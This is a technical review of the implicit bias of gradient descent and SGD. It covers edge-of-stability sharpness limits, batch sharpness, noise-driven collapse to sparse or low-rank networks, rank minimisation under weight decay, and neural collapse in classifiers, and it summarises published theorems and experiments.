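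In the two-weight example, a step size of η = 0.25 gives a sharpness limit of 8. Gradient flow from (0.1, 3) ends near (0.33, 3.02), where the sharpness is 9.2 and the factor 1 − ηh is −1.3. Suppose a small disturbance changes the product ab to 1.01 and leaves the imbalance a² − b² at −8.99. Under gradient descent, the error ab − 1 changes sign at every step and grows by about 30%. After 19 steps the error is −0.97, and the loss has risen from 0.00005 to 0.47.

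Errors of that size also change the imbalance, because each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Its magnitude falls from 8.99 to about 6.25, which brings the sharpness below 8, and the oscillation dies out. The run settles near (0.40, 2.53), where the sharpness is 6.6. Researchers call it a catapult when the loss spikes and the model then ends up somewhere flatter.

The limit rules out some optima but does not rank the rest. With η = 0.25, gradient descent can stay at any point of the curve ab = 1 whose sharpness is between 2 and 8, and which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the path. In a run from (0.01, 0.3), the sharpness never reaches the limit. In linear regression the Hessian is the same at every solution, so the limit allows all of them or none.

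### The limit for small batches

Each step of SGD follows the loss of one batch, and the curvature of that loss varies from batch to batch. Take a single direction, and let h be the average curvature over the examples and v its variance. The average curvature of a random batch then has variance qv, where q = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), or about 1/B for a large data set. At an optimum that fits every example, a step multiplies u by 1 minus η times the batch's curvature. The average square of that factor is (1 − ηh)² + η²qv. It is at most 1, so that the average of u² stays bounded, only if

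h + qv/h ≤ 2/η.

The extra term comes from batches whose curvature is too high for the step size, and batches with low curvature do not offset their effect. Gradient noise at the optimum does not contribute, because it is zero.

Suppose the inputs in the two-weight example are standard Gaussian, and the task is still to return the input unchanged. The curvature for an input x is x²(a² + b²), which has mean a² + b² and variance 2(a² + b²)². The condition becomes (a² + b²)(1 + 2q) ≤ 2/η. For η = 0.25 and a large data set, the limits are as follows.

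| Batch size | Largest stable sharpness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 5.33 |
| 32 | 7.53 |
| Full data set | 8.00 |

Wu, Ma and E (2018) gave a sufficient condition for this kind of stability, but only in implicit form. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact threshold for models with many parameters. The threshold uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix in place of the largest Hessian eigenvalue. For d parameters the matrix has d² rows, because it tracks how the displacements of every pair of parameters vary together. It is far too large to compute for a real network, so they also proved a simpler necessary condition, which is the inequality above with h as the largest Hessian eigenvalue and v as the variance of the examples' curvature in that direction.

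Reducing the batch size can only lower the stability threshold. The threshold for a given batch size is the same as for a procedure that randomly mixes full-batch and single-example steps. At a batch size of 32, about one step in 32 uses a single example, so Mulayoff and Michaeli expected training with moderate batches to behave much like full-batch training. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on part of MNIST with a squared loss, starting from large weights so that the nearest optimum was unstable. For batches of 32 or more, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was close to 2/η, where η is the step size. For batches of 1 or 2 it was far lower, but a lower bound on the exact stability measure matched 2/η over a wide range of step sizes.

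According to *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023), the gap between SGD's threshold and 2/η is often very small at practical batch sizes. But the batch size at which SGD starts to resemble gradient descent depends on how much curvature varies between examples, and the gap was wide at a batch size of 50 in experiments on harder images.

### Why training reaches the limit

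The limit on sharpness matters in practice because full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually reaches it, as Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rises for much of training, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reaches 2/η. It then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a regime known as the edge of stability.

In the two-weight example, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises from 1.04 at the start (0.01, 0.3) to 2.00 at the end of gradient flow, because the weights have to grow to fit the target. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) studies sharpening in a slightly larger model, a linear network with one unit in each hidden layer. It defines the difficulty Q of a data set as, in effect, the squared length of the smallest coefficient vector with which a linear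 model fits the data. With two balanced layers, the main term of the sharpness at a global optimum is √Q times the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. Adding data raises Q but leaves that eigenvalue roughly unchanged, which explains why larger data sets produce more sharpening. The model also reproduces the greater sharpening of deeper networks and larger batches, and Q predicts the degree of sharpening in larger nonlinear networks.

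These results are for a squared loss. With cross-entropy, sharpness falls again late in training as the margin grows.

### How the sharpness stabilises itself

Gradient descent on a purely quadratic loss diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η. Damian, Nichani and Lee explained why neural network training usually does not diverge at that point, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) extended their argument to small batches in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*.

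Let S be the largest Hessian eigenvalue, s the amount by which it exceeds 2/η, and u the displacement along the steepest direction. Since η(2/η + s) = 2 + ηs, one step changes u to

−(1 + ηs)u.

The oscillation grows when s is positive and shrinks when s is negative. At a displacement u, the loss also slopes towards settings where S is smaller, by u²/2 times the gradient of S, just as it does for a noisy model on a valley floor. This is the cubic term of the loss. Together with progressive sharpening, it changes s at each step by

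η(α − βu²/2).

Here α is the rate at which following the gradient of the loss raises S, and β is the squared length of the gradient of S, excluding its component along the steepest direction. When S passes 2/η, the oscillation grows until u² exceeds 2α/β. The cubic term then outweighs the sharpening, S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpening resumes. In the two-weight run above, the model had fitted its data after the catapult, so α was close to zero and the sharpness stayed at 6.6 instead of climbing back to 8.

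With small batches, the noise in the gradient also pushes u at every step. Let σ² be the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction, so that a step adds η²σ² to the average of u². The sharpness is steady only if u² still averages 2α/β, and u² is steady only if

(1 + ηs)² · 2α/β + η²σ² = 2α/β.

For small ηs this gives s = −ηβσ²/(4α). The noise keeps the oscillation going without help from instability, so the sharpness has to settle below 2/η, where the oscillation would otherwise die out. The formula for the gap between 2/η and the largest eigenvalue is therefore

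ηβσ²/(4α).

The gap grows with noisier gradients and a stronger cubic term, and shrinks with faster progressive sharpening. Because σ² is proportional to 1/B for small batches, the formula predicts that halving the batch size doubles the gap.

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared loss and no momentum or weight decay. They used η = 0.01, which puts the limit, 2/η, at 200. In a fully connected network, the largest eigenvalue settled at about 208 with the full batch, 207 with batches of 1,000 and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it was 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank with batch size B in proportion to B⁻¹·²⁷, compared with a predicted B⁻¹.

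These tests support the direction of the effect more than the formula itself. The measured α was often negative because the theory defines it along a smooth reference path, while the experiments measured it on the oscillating run. The predicted size of the gap therefore remains unconfirmed. Under the formula, the gap would grow with the step size η if α, β and σ² stayed fixed. At a batch size of 200, it fell from 4.3 to 2.3 as η rose from 0.005 to 0.02, which Liao and colleagues attribute to changes in α and β. With cross-entropy, the convolutional network never reached the edge of stability. Its sharpness peaked at around 85 to 105 and then fell below 20, whatever the batch size.

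### The curvature that a batch sees

If small-batch training settles below 2/η, the largest eigenvalue of the full loss cannot be what limits it. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does settle at 2/η. A batch with gradient g and Hessian H takes a step of −ηg, which changes the loss on that batch by approximately

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Averaged over batches, this change is negative only while the average of gᵀHg, divided by the average of ‖g‖², stays below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano call this ratio batch sharpness. It measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's step. With the full batch, it is the curvature along the gradient, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of H.

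In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with a squared loss, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed there at every batch size. The largest eigenvalue stopped at a lower level. Changing the settings partway through training showed that batch sharpness, not the largest eigenvalue, set the limit. Raising the step size or reducing the batch size caused a catapult, although the largest eigenvalue was below both the old limit and the new one. Lowering the step size restarted progressive sharpening. If batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the average squared batch gradient provably grows exponentially within the region where the loss is approximately quadratic.

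The two papers differ on the gap. Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law in the batch size across their networks, and the final level of the largest eigenvalue depended on the run's earlier history. They also added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent, either equal in every direction or matched to the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance. Neither kind lowered the largest eigenvalue as small batches did. Only noise that randomly reweighted the examples, which varied the Hessian as well as the gradient, had that effect. The formula of Liao and colleagues includes the variance of the gradient but not of the Hessian, so these results suggest that it is incomplete. The finding that batch sharpness settles near 2/η is better supported, at least for image classifiers trained with a squared loss and a constant step size, because both groups observed it.

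Momentum raises the sharpness limit for large batches and lowers it for small ones. For momentum parameter m and step size η, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives a limit of 2(1 + m)/η for large batches, as in classical theory, and 2(1 − m)/η for small ones. With m = 0.9 and η = 0.01, these limits are 380 and 20, compared with 200 without momentum. The small-batch limit equals that of plain SGD with steps ten times as large.

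### What stability implies about the function

A bound on curvature is a statement about weights, but in small networks it also restricts the function. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer of any width and a squared loss. The output f(x) is made of straight pieces, and its roughness is the total change of slope at the kinks between them. If the loss is twice differentiable at the solution and its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, then

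∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + X√(2L),

where L is the training loss and X is the largest size of an input, or 1 if that is larger. The integral adds up the changes of slope, each weighted by g(x). This weight depends only on the training inputs. It is usually largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the edges, because a unit whose kink lies near the edge is active on few examples and adds little curvature. At zero loss, a step size of 0.1 allows a weighted roughness of 9.5, and a step size of 0.5 allows 1.5.

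With noisy labels, this limit can exclude every global optimum. A function that passes through n noisy points has to bend sharply between neighbouring points. Qiao and colleagues showed that, for evenly spaced inputs, the weighted roughness of such a function grows at least in proportion to n². Gradient descent can therefore stay at such a solution only if its step size is at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is. With larger steps it settles on a smoother function that does not fit the noise.

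They used this to bound the error in the interior of the data. If the network's training loss is no higher than the true function's, its squared error against the true function there falls as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. That is the best possible rate for functions of this kind, and kernel methods cannot beat n^(−2/3). The theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss, although it did in their experiments. The step size has a best value, because steps that are too large allow only solutions too smooth to match the true function.

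The bound weakens quickly as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for inputs spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. Its weight falls roughly like (1 − t)^(d+2) at a fraction t of the way to the edge. Halfway out, the weight is about 0.125 in one dimension and 0.0002 in ten, so in high dimensions the bound barely restricts kinks in most of the ball.

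As a result, the gap between training and test error of the worst stable solution shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving the gap takes at least 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 47 million times as much in fifty. For the solutions with small weights that weight decay favours, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough.

The bad solutions use many units that each fire on only a few examples. Such a unit can have large weights and still add little to the average curvature. In an experiment with 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, gradient descent with η = 0.9 hovered at the edge of stability. By the end, each unit was active on at most a tenth of the data, and the squared error against the true function was 1.1, about the variance of the noise. A run with weight decay and a step size of 0.01 had an error of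 0.055. Large steps did not prevent overfitting, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay because the step size also differed.

How much stability helps generalisation depends on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that when all the inputs lie on a sphere, a network with at most one unit per example can fit any labels with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest size of a label. With 1,000 examples and labels no larger than 1, gradient descent could stay at that solution with any step size up to 1.99. This works because a hyperplane can separate any single point on a sphere from the others. If the data instead lie in a few flat pieces of dimension m, the generalisation gap shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), regardless of the number of input coordinates.

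Training followed the same pattern. With 50 input coordinates and a noise variance of 1, the error against the true function was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Networks also fitted the noise quickly with Gaussian inputs, but with MNIST images they fitted little of it for tens of thousands of steps.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues argue that flatness cannot explain why a network predicts well, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a solution sharper or flatter without changing the function the network computes.

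Rescaling the weights can raise a solution's sharpness without limit, but can lower it only to a minimum that depends on the function. In the two-weight model, fitting a target t requires ab = t, so the sharpness a² + b² is at least 2|t|. With η = 0.25, gradient descent cannot stay at any solution for a target of 5, because even the flattest has a sharpness of 10, above the stability limit of 2/η = 8. This limit excludes every function whose minimum sharpness exceeds it. For other functions, it excludes only the copies that are too sharp.

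For one-dimensional ReLU networks, the bound of Qiao and colleagues gives a general version of the same reply. It holds at every setting of the weights where the loss is twice differentiable, so rescaling the weights cannot make a solution flat if its function is rough. For these networks, the objection shows that a sharp solution can predict well, but not that a flat one can be rough in the middle of the data.

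The objection is stronger against comparisons of sharpness between trained networks. Yoo and colleagues' bounds for two-layer linear networks depend on the imbalance between the layers as well as on the data. Batch noise often reduces this imbalance and brings a network closer to the lowest sharpness possible for its function, though unequal label noise can move it away again. Lower sharpness is therefore weak evidence of a better function unless the networks' layers are similarly balanced.

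Replacing the measured sharpness with the lowest sharpness among all parameter settings that compute the same function would remove this problem, but not the one that arises in high dimensions. The network that memorises arbitrary labels on a sphere has a largest Hessian eigenvalue close to 1, and the minimum for its function can be no higher.

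## Attraction to sparse and low-rank networks

Large steps exclude solutions that are too sharp, and noise moves a model slowly among the others. Noise can also permanently remove parts of a network, because SGD cannot leave certain regions of parameter space, such as the one where all of a unit's weights are zero. Noise that shrinks along with the weights can pull a model into such a region even where reducing the training loss would move it away. Weight decay also pulls weights toward zero, so it is often hard to tell how much the noise contributes.

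### Regions that SGD cannot leave

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set as a region of parameter space that SGD never leaves once inside, whatever the batches and step size. A single parameter setting that fits every example perfectly is a trivial case. Neural networks also have much larger invariant sets because of how their units are connected.

Suppose a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function passes through the origin, as the ReLU does. The gradient for the outgoing weights is a multiple of the unit's output, and the gradients for the incoming weights and bias are multiples of the outgoing weights. All of these gradients are therefore zero on every batch, and SGD never changes the unit. Similarly, two units in the same layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights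 receive the same gradient from every batch. They stay identical, so the network can compute only what a network with one fewer unit could.

A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 200 regions of weight space in which a given unit is dead and 9,900 in which a given pair of units in the same layer is identical. Weight decay doesn't move the weights out of these regions either, because it multiplies all weights by the same factor. Residual connections make the conditions stricter, because units linked by a skip connection must all be dead, or all match their counterparts, at the same time.

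### Noise that shrinks with the weight

Let w be a weight close to an invariant set at w = 0. The gradient and the noise both vanish at zero, so near zero both are roughly proportional to w:

dw = −hw dt + sw dW.

Here h is the curvature of the loss at zero, s is the relative strength of the noise, and dW is a random increment with variance dt. The logarithm of w then drifts at the rate

−(h + s²/2).

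The extra s²/2 arises because a rise and a fall of equal percentage leave the weight smaller than it started. The weight tends to zero whenever h is above −s²/2, so it can do so even where zero is a local maximum of the loss.

For example, with h = −0.1 and s = 0.5, the drift is −0.025. After 100 units of time, the median weight is 8% of its initial size, but the average is about 22,000 times that size because a few runs grow enormously. In a network, the loss rises again at large weights, which stops this growth.

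Chen and colleagues proved this condition for SGD's continuous-time approximation, in which s² is proportional to η/B. They illustrated it with the loss ¼(w² − 1.5)², which has two minima and a maximum at zero between them. The predicted threshold is s = √3, about 1.73. In simulations with s = 0.1, the runs gathered around the minima. With s = 1 they spread towards zero, and with s = 2.5 they collapsed onto the maximum.

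The two-weight example has such a trap at a = b = 0, where the model outputs zero. Near that point, with target t and fresh label noise ε, one step multiplies a + b by 1 + η(t + ε), and the average change in its logarithm is about ηt − η²σ²/2. The model therefore learns the target only if t exceeds ησ²/2. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.005, so the model learns a target of 1 but not a target of 0.004. Chen and colleagues proved a condition of the same form for a single unit with a smooth activation, with the slope of the best straight-line fit in place of t.

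None of these calculations includes weight decay, so gradient noise alone can be enough to drive a network toward a sparse or low-rank solution, provided the noise persists. If the rest of the network fits every example exactly, a weak unit receives no gradient noise and its weights stop changing.

Attraction is harder to guarantee with many weights. Noise along the line between the weights and the invariant set pulls them in, but noise perpendicular to that line carries them further away. If the noise were equally strong in k directions perpendicular to the set, the logarithm of the distance would drift at −(h + s²(1 − k/2)). The noise would then attract when k = 1, have no net effect when k = 2 and repel for larger k. Collapse in a real network depends on the noise being concentrated in a few directions, and Chen and colleagues' theorem for this case gives only a sufficient condition.

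### Weak patterns that noise removes

The threshold ησ²/2 also determines which parts of a larger task a network learns. Chen and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network whose targets came from a low-rank matrix plus fixed errors. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, starting weights and noise, each singular value of the learned matrix evolves separately towards the strength of the corresponding pattern in the data. Fresh label noise of variance σ² shrinks all the singular values and reduces the weakest to zero. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formula for the long-run distribution to ησ² = 0.4.

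| Strength of pattern in the data | Most likely learned value | Average learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The average shortfall above the threshold is ησ²/2, the same as a weight penalty of that strength would cause without noise.

This loss of capacity helps if the weak patterns come mostly from errors in the data. In a test with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 1,024 examples, the true matrix had rank 8. Training ran for 50,000 steps at a step size of 3.0 and then for 10,000 at 0.3. Runs with more label noise ended with lower test loss. At the smaller step size, many of the collapsed patterns lie above the new threshold, but they start so close to zero that they take a long time to grow. The benefit therefore depends on stopping training before they grow.

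The threshold depends only on a pattern's strength, so it removes weak real patterns as readily as weak patterns that come from errors. The network in this test also had far fewer weights than equations to satisfy, so its errors could never vanish, as they can in an overparameterised network.

### Vanished and merged units in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth alternative, because the ReLU's rescaling symmetry may create further invariant sets. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer. They then merged any remaining units whose weights differed by less than 10% of their norms, and reported the share of independent units left in each layer.

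After training, several layers had large clusters of nearly identical units, while others showed little collapse. Units within a cluster matched in both incoming and outgoing weights, as an invariant set requires. In VGG-16, the share of independent units dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Much of the added width was therefore redundant.

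Larger step sizes generally left fewer independent units, and so did more fresh label noise. The theory predicts that halving the batch size has the same effect as doubling the step size, but changing the batch size produced complex shifts with no steady trend. Chen and colleagues suspect that sampling without replacement and random image transformations are responsible.

They also tested the link between collapse and accuracy. At a step size of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps. They then lowered the step size to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Networks that trained longer at 0.1 had fewer independent units at the time of the drop and higher final test accuracy. This agrees with the account of collapse, but other changes during the plateau could also have raised the accuracy.

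All of these runs used momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay shrinks weak units and the difference between two similar units. In the drift formula, a penalty of λ‖θ‖² adds 2λ to h. The label-noise experiments kept weight decay fixed, so they are good evidence that noise contributes to the collapse, but they don't show that noise alone is enough.

### Falling rank without weight decay

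Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion proved in *SGD vs GD* that noise is enough to lower the rank of the weights in two-layer linear networks. They put the weights of both layers into one matrix M, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input and output, and tracked the determinant of MᵀM, which is the product of the squared singular values of M.

A gradient step multiplies M by I + ηJ, where J is a symmetric matrix built from the current errors, with zeros on its diagonal. To second order, the determinant of I + ηJ is

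1 + η tr J − (η²/2) tr J².

The trace of J is zero, so the first-order term is zero, and tr J² is positive whenever J is not zero. Each such step therefore shrinks the determinant slightly, by the same kind of cancellation that shrinks the imbalance in the two-weight example.

Gradient flow has no second-order term and keeps the determinant constant. In the continuous-time version of training with fresh label noise, the determinant decays exponentially to zero from any initialisation. With batch noise alone, the total decay depends on the loss accumulated over training. As in diagonal networks, slower training simplifies the weights more, and the decay can stop before the determinant reaches zero.

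The theorem doesn't imply that M has low rank, because one vanishing singular value is enough to bring the determinant to zero and the others may stay large. It is also informative only when the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and outputs together, since otherwise the determinant is zero from the start. Even when M does lose rank, the function the network computes needn't change. With five inputs and two outputs, M can have rank seven, but rank two is enough to represent any linear map between them.

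Varre and colleagues also derived an equation for the individual singular values of the first layer, for networks with one output and uncorrelated inputs. In this equation, noise pulls the singular values towards zero and pushes them apart, so that the larger ones grow at the expense of the smaller ones. Varre and colleagues point out that the noise structure Chen and colleagues assumed rules out this repulsion. The equation remains unsolved. A small experiment by Varre and colleagues suggests that the effect extends beyond linear networks. When three ReLU units generated the targets, the hidden units of a wider ReLU network trained with label noise lined up with the directions of those three units.

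### One-way jumps to lower rank

In deeper linear networks with weight decay, the loss can have separate local minima of different ranks, and full-batch gradient descent stays at whichever one it reaches. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, showed that in matrix completion with networks of three or more layers, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but not back.

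SGD can't return to a higher rank because the gradient of the data loss is too weak to regrow a direction that has nearly vanished. Suppose one direction of the learned matrix is the product of L equal weights w. The data gradient increases w at a rate of at most g·w^(L−1), for some constant g, and weight decay reduces it at a rate of 2λw. With two layers, both rates are proportional to w, so a tiny weight can grow if g is larger than 2λ. With three layers, weight decay is stronger whenever w is below 2λ/g. For g = 1 and λ = 0.001, any weight below 0.002 keeps shrinking, whichever entries SGD samples.

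SGD can jump to a lower rank when it happens to sample only entries from the same r columns of the matrix for long enough. Weight decay then shrinks the part of the network that produces the other columns almost to zero, which leaves a matrix of rank about r. Wang and Jacot proved that, for small enough step sizes, SGD reaches the low-rank region with probability 1 and never leaves it.

Weight decay and batch noise are both necessary here. Without weight decay, SGD stops at an exact fit, and without batch noise, the model stays at its local minimum.

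Wang and Jacot use the result to criticise models of SGD that add Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, because such noise always allows a jump back. Noise that vanishes at the invariant set, as in Chen and colleagues' continuous model, avoids much of this problem. With such noise, a run that starts close enough to an attracting set stays close with high probability, but not with certainty, because Gaussian increments are unbounded.

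The theorem's main weakness is the waiting time. Its lower bound on the chance of a jump to rank r in a d × d matrix is (r/d)^T, where T is of order 1/(λη). For a 2 × 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50 and the bound is around 10⁻¹⁵. In practice, jumps can be far more frequent. Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network of width 100 on a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries of 1, one off-diagonal entry of 0.25 and the other missing. Filling the gap with 4 gives a matrix of rank one. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the network dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times during the run and continued training the copies with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02. Only copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry.

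Deeper networks were more likely to jump. With 0.1 in place of 0.25, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did. However, the high-noise phase always combined a large step size with strong weight decay, and the low-noise phase reduced both, so the experiments don't show how much of the drop in rank required random batches.

Shuffling the data may prevent the jumps altogether, because the long sequence of samples from the same columns that a jump needs must then fit within one epoch. If jumps remain possible, long enough training ends in the region of rank one or less, even if the data require a higher rank, because that region is also a trap. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training long enough for the surplus rank to disappear, but not much longer.

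### Batch size, step size and weight decay

A different argument applies to almost any architecture. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, start from the fact that weight decay multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηλ at every step. After k steps, a weight matrix consists of its old value times (1 − 2ηλ)^k plus a weighted sum of the last k batch gradients. In a fully connected layer, each example's gradient has rank at most one, so this sum has rank at most kB. Choosing k large enough to make the old part negligible shows that the matrix, scaled to unit norm, ends within ε of one whose rank is at most

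B log(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

For a convolutional layer, the bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of image patches the layer processes. The proof requires weight decay and assumes that the norm of the matrix converges during training. It does not require randomness, so it also holds if the batches come in a fixed order.

The bound on rank doesn't depend on width, but it is usually too loose to constrain a real network. With B = 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3.8 million. Galanti and colleagues obtained a bound below the width in a network with layers of 10,000 units, using batches of six and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.3, that bound is about 7,100.

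The bound is mainly useful for suggesting whether rank will rise or fall, and experiments matched the suggested direction. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs without momentum, and measured each layer's rank as the number of singular values above 0.1% of the largest. The average rank fell with smaller batches, larger step sizes and stronger weight decay. Fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank. This is consistent with Varre and colleagues' theorem, which assumes label noise that never fades, because these networks were trained on fixed labels.

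Part of the batch-size effect may come from the number of updates rather than the noise. Weight decay acts at every update, and small batches give more updates in a fixed number of epochs. In another paper titled *SGD vs GD* (2024), Xu, Galanti and colleagues analysed this for linear regression with more input features than examples. Weight decay shrinks the part of the starting weights that the data don't constrain towards zero, at the same rate per update under SGD and full-batch gradient descent. With 50,000 images, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this part falls to about 2% of its initial size after 100 epochs with batches of 128, but only to 99% with the full batch.

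Both sets of image-classifier experiments fit this explanation. Galanti and colleagues held the number of epochs fixed and found that smaller batches steadily lowered the rank. Chen and colleagues held the number of steps fixed and found no steady trend in the number of independent units. The comparison is only suggestive, because rank and the number of independent units are different measures.

Weight decay also helps to sustain batch noise. With a squared loss, the penalty prevents an exact fit, so individual batches keep moving the weights in different directions after the average gradient has reached zero.

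Low rank appears to improve test accuracy only slightly. Among ResNet-18 models that all fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy, but batch size can also affect accuracy in other ways. In the published version of *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (2025), Galanti, Siegel and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on test performance as noticeable but marginal.

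## Neural collapse in the last layer

Training can lower the rank of a network's weights, and it often gives the last layer of an image classifier an even more regular structure, called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of all the images in a class become nearly identical, and the class centres spread out symmetrically. Neural collapse matters for implicit bias because a network can fit its training data perfectly without it.

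### The four properties

A classifier turns each image into a vector of features h, the activations of its last hidden layer. It then computes a score wₖ·h + bₖ for each class k and picks the class with the highest score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported four changes that continue after a network classifies almost every training image correctly:

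- The features of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all the features, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
- Each weight vector wₖ lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network's decisions approach a simple rule: pick the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the symmetric arrangement is an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Up to scale and rotation, the class means are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the angle between any two is 120°, which has cosine −½. With four classes, the means form a regular tetrahedron and the cosine is −⅓, and with K classes the cosine is −1/(K − 1). The arrangement spans only K − 1 dimensions, so after full collapse the centred features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which belong to ten classes, would have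 rank nine.

The last two properties follow from the first two if the last layer is the best one for its features. Papyan and colleagues proved this for the squared loss and for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches on fixed features under cross-entropy. In the triangle, the maximum-margin weights are unique, so they must share the triangle's symmetry, and each one points at its own class mean. The score μₖ·h is then highest for the class whose mean μₖ is nearest to h, because

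‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μₖ·h + ‖μₖ‖²

and all the means have the same length.

### The original experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image data sets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. Each data set had the same number of images in every class, and they used no data augmentation. The networks came from three families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and were deeper for harder data. They trained with cross-entropy loss and SGD with momentum for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, continuing long after the training error had effectively reached zero. For each combination of network and data set, they tried 10 or 25 step sizes and kept the run with the lowest final test error.

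The ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread of the class means kept falling after the training error had reached zero. The lengths of the class means became more uniform, the cosines of the angles between the means approached −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, and the rescaled weights moved towards the rescaled means. The share of test images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule also fell towards zero.

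Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. It fell in the other three, including from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet on ImageNet. The median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The step size also dropped tenfold twice during each run, so collapse is not the only possible cause of the gains.

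Every run used SGD with a batch size of 128 (256 for ImageNet) and weight decay of 0.0005 (0.0001 for ImageNet). The experiments therefore show that collapse is common under standard training, but they cannot show which part of the procedure produces it.

### A square and a tetrahedron

Most of the theory uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the features of each training image as free variables and trains them together with the last layer's weights. The justification is that an overparameterised network could give its training images almost any features. The model leaves out the images, so it cannot predict anything about new ones.

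With cross-entropy and no weight decay, minimising the loss does not require collapse. As in linear classification, the loss tends to zero as the weights and features grow along any direction that classifies every training example correctly, so the direction they follow depends on training.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, described a case with four classes and one example in each. In suitable coordinates, the features are the corners of a square, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each weight vector equals the features of its class. Neighbouring classes are 90° apart and opposite classes 180°, but under neural collapse every pair would be about 109° apart.

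Under gradient flow, this square grows but keeps its shape. Each example pulls the weights of its own class towards its features and pushes the weights of the other classes away. For the class at (1, 0), the pushes from the classes at (0, 1) and (0, −1) cancel, and the push from the class at (−1, 0) is in the direction (1, 0). The loss therefore tends to zero without collapse.

The tetrahedron separates the classes more efficiently. If all weights and features have length 1, the correct score in the square exceeds the scores of the neighbouring classes by 1 and that of the opposite class by 2. In the tetrahedron it exceeds all three by 1.33. The margin is the smallest gap, so the tetrahedron has the larger margin. Ji and colleagues proved that, for K classes with n examples each, the margin is at most

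(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K − 1)√n),

where W holds all the weights and H all the features. Only a collapsed solution with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ reaches this limit.

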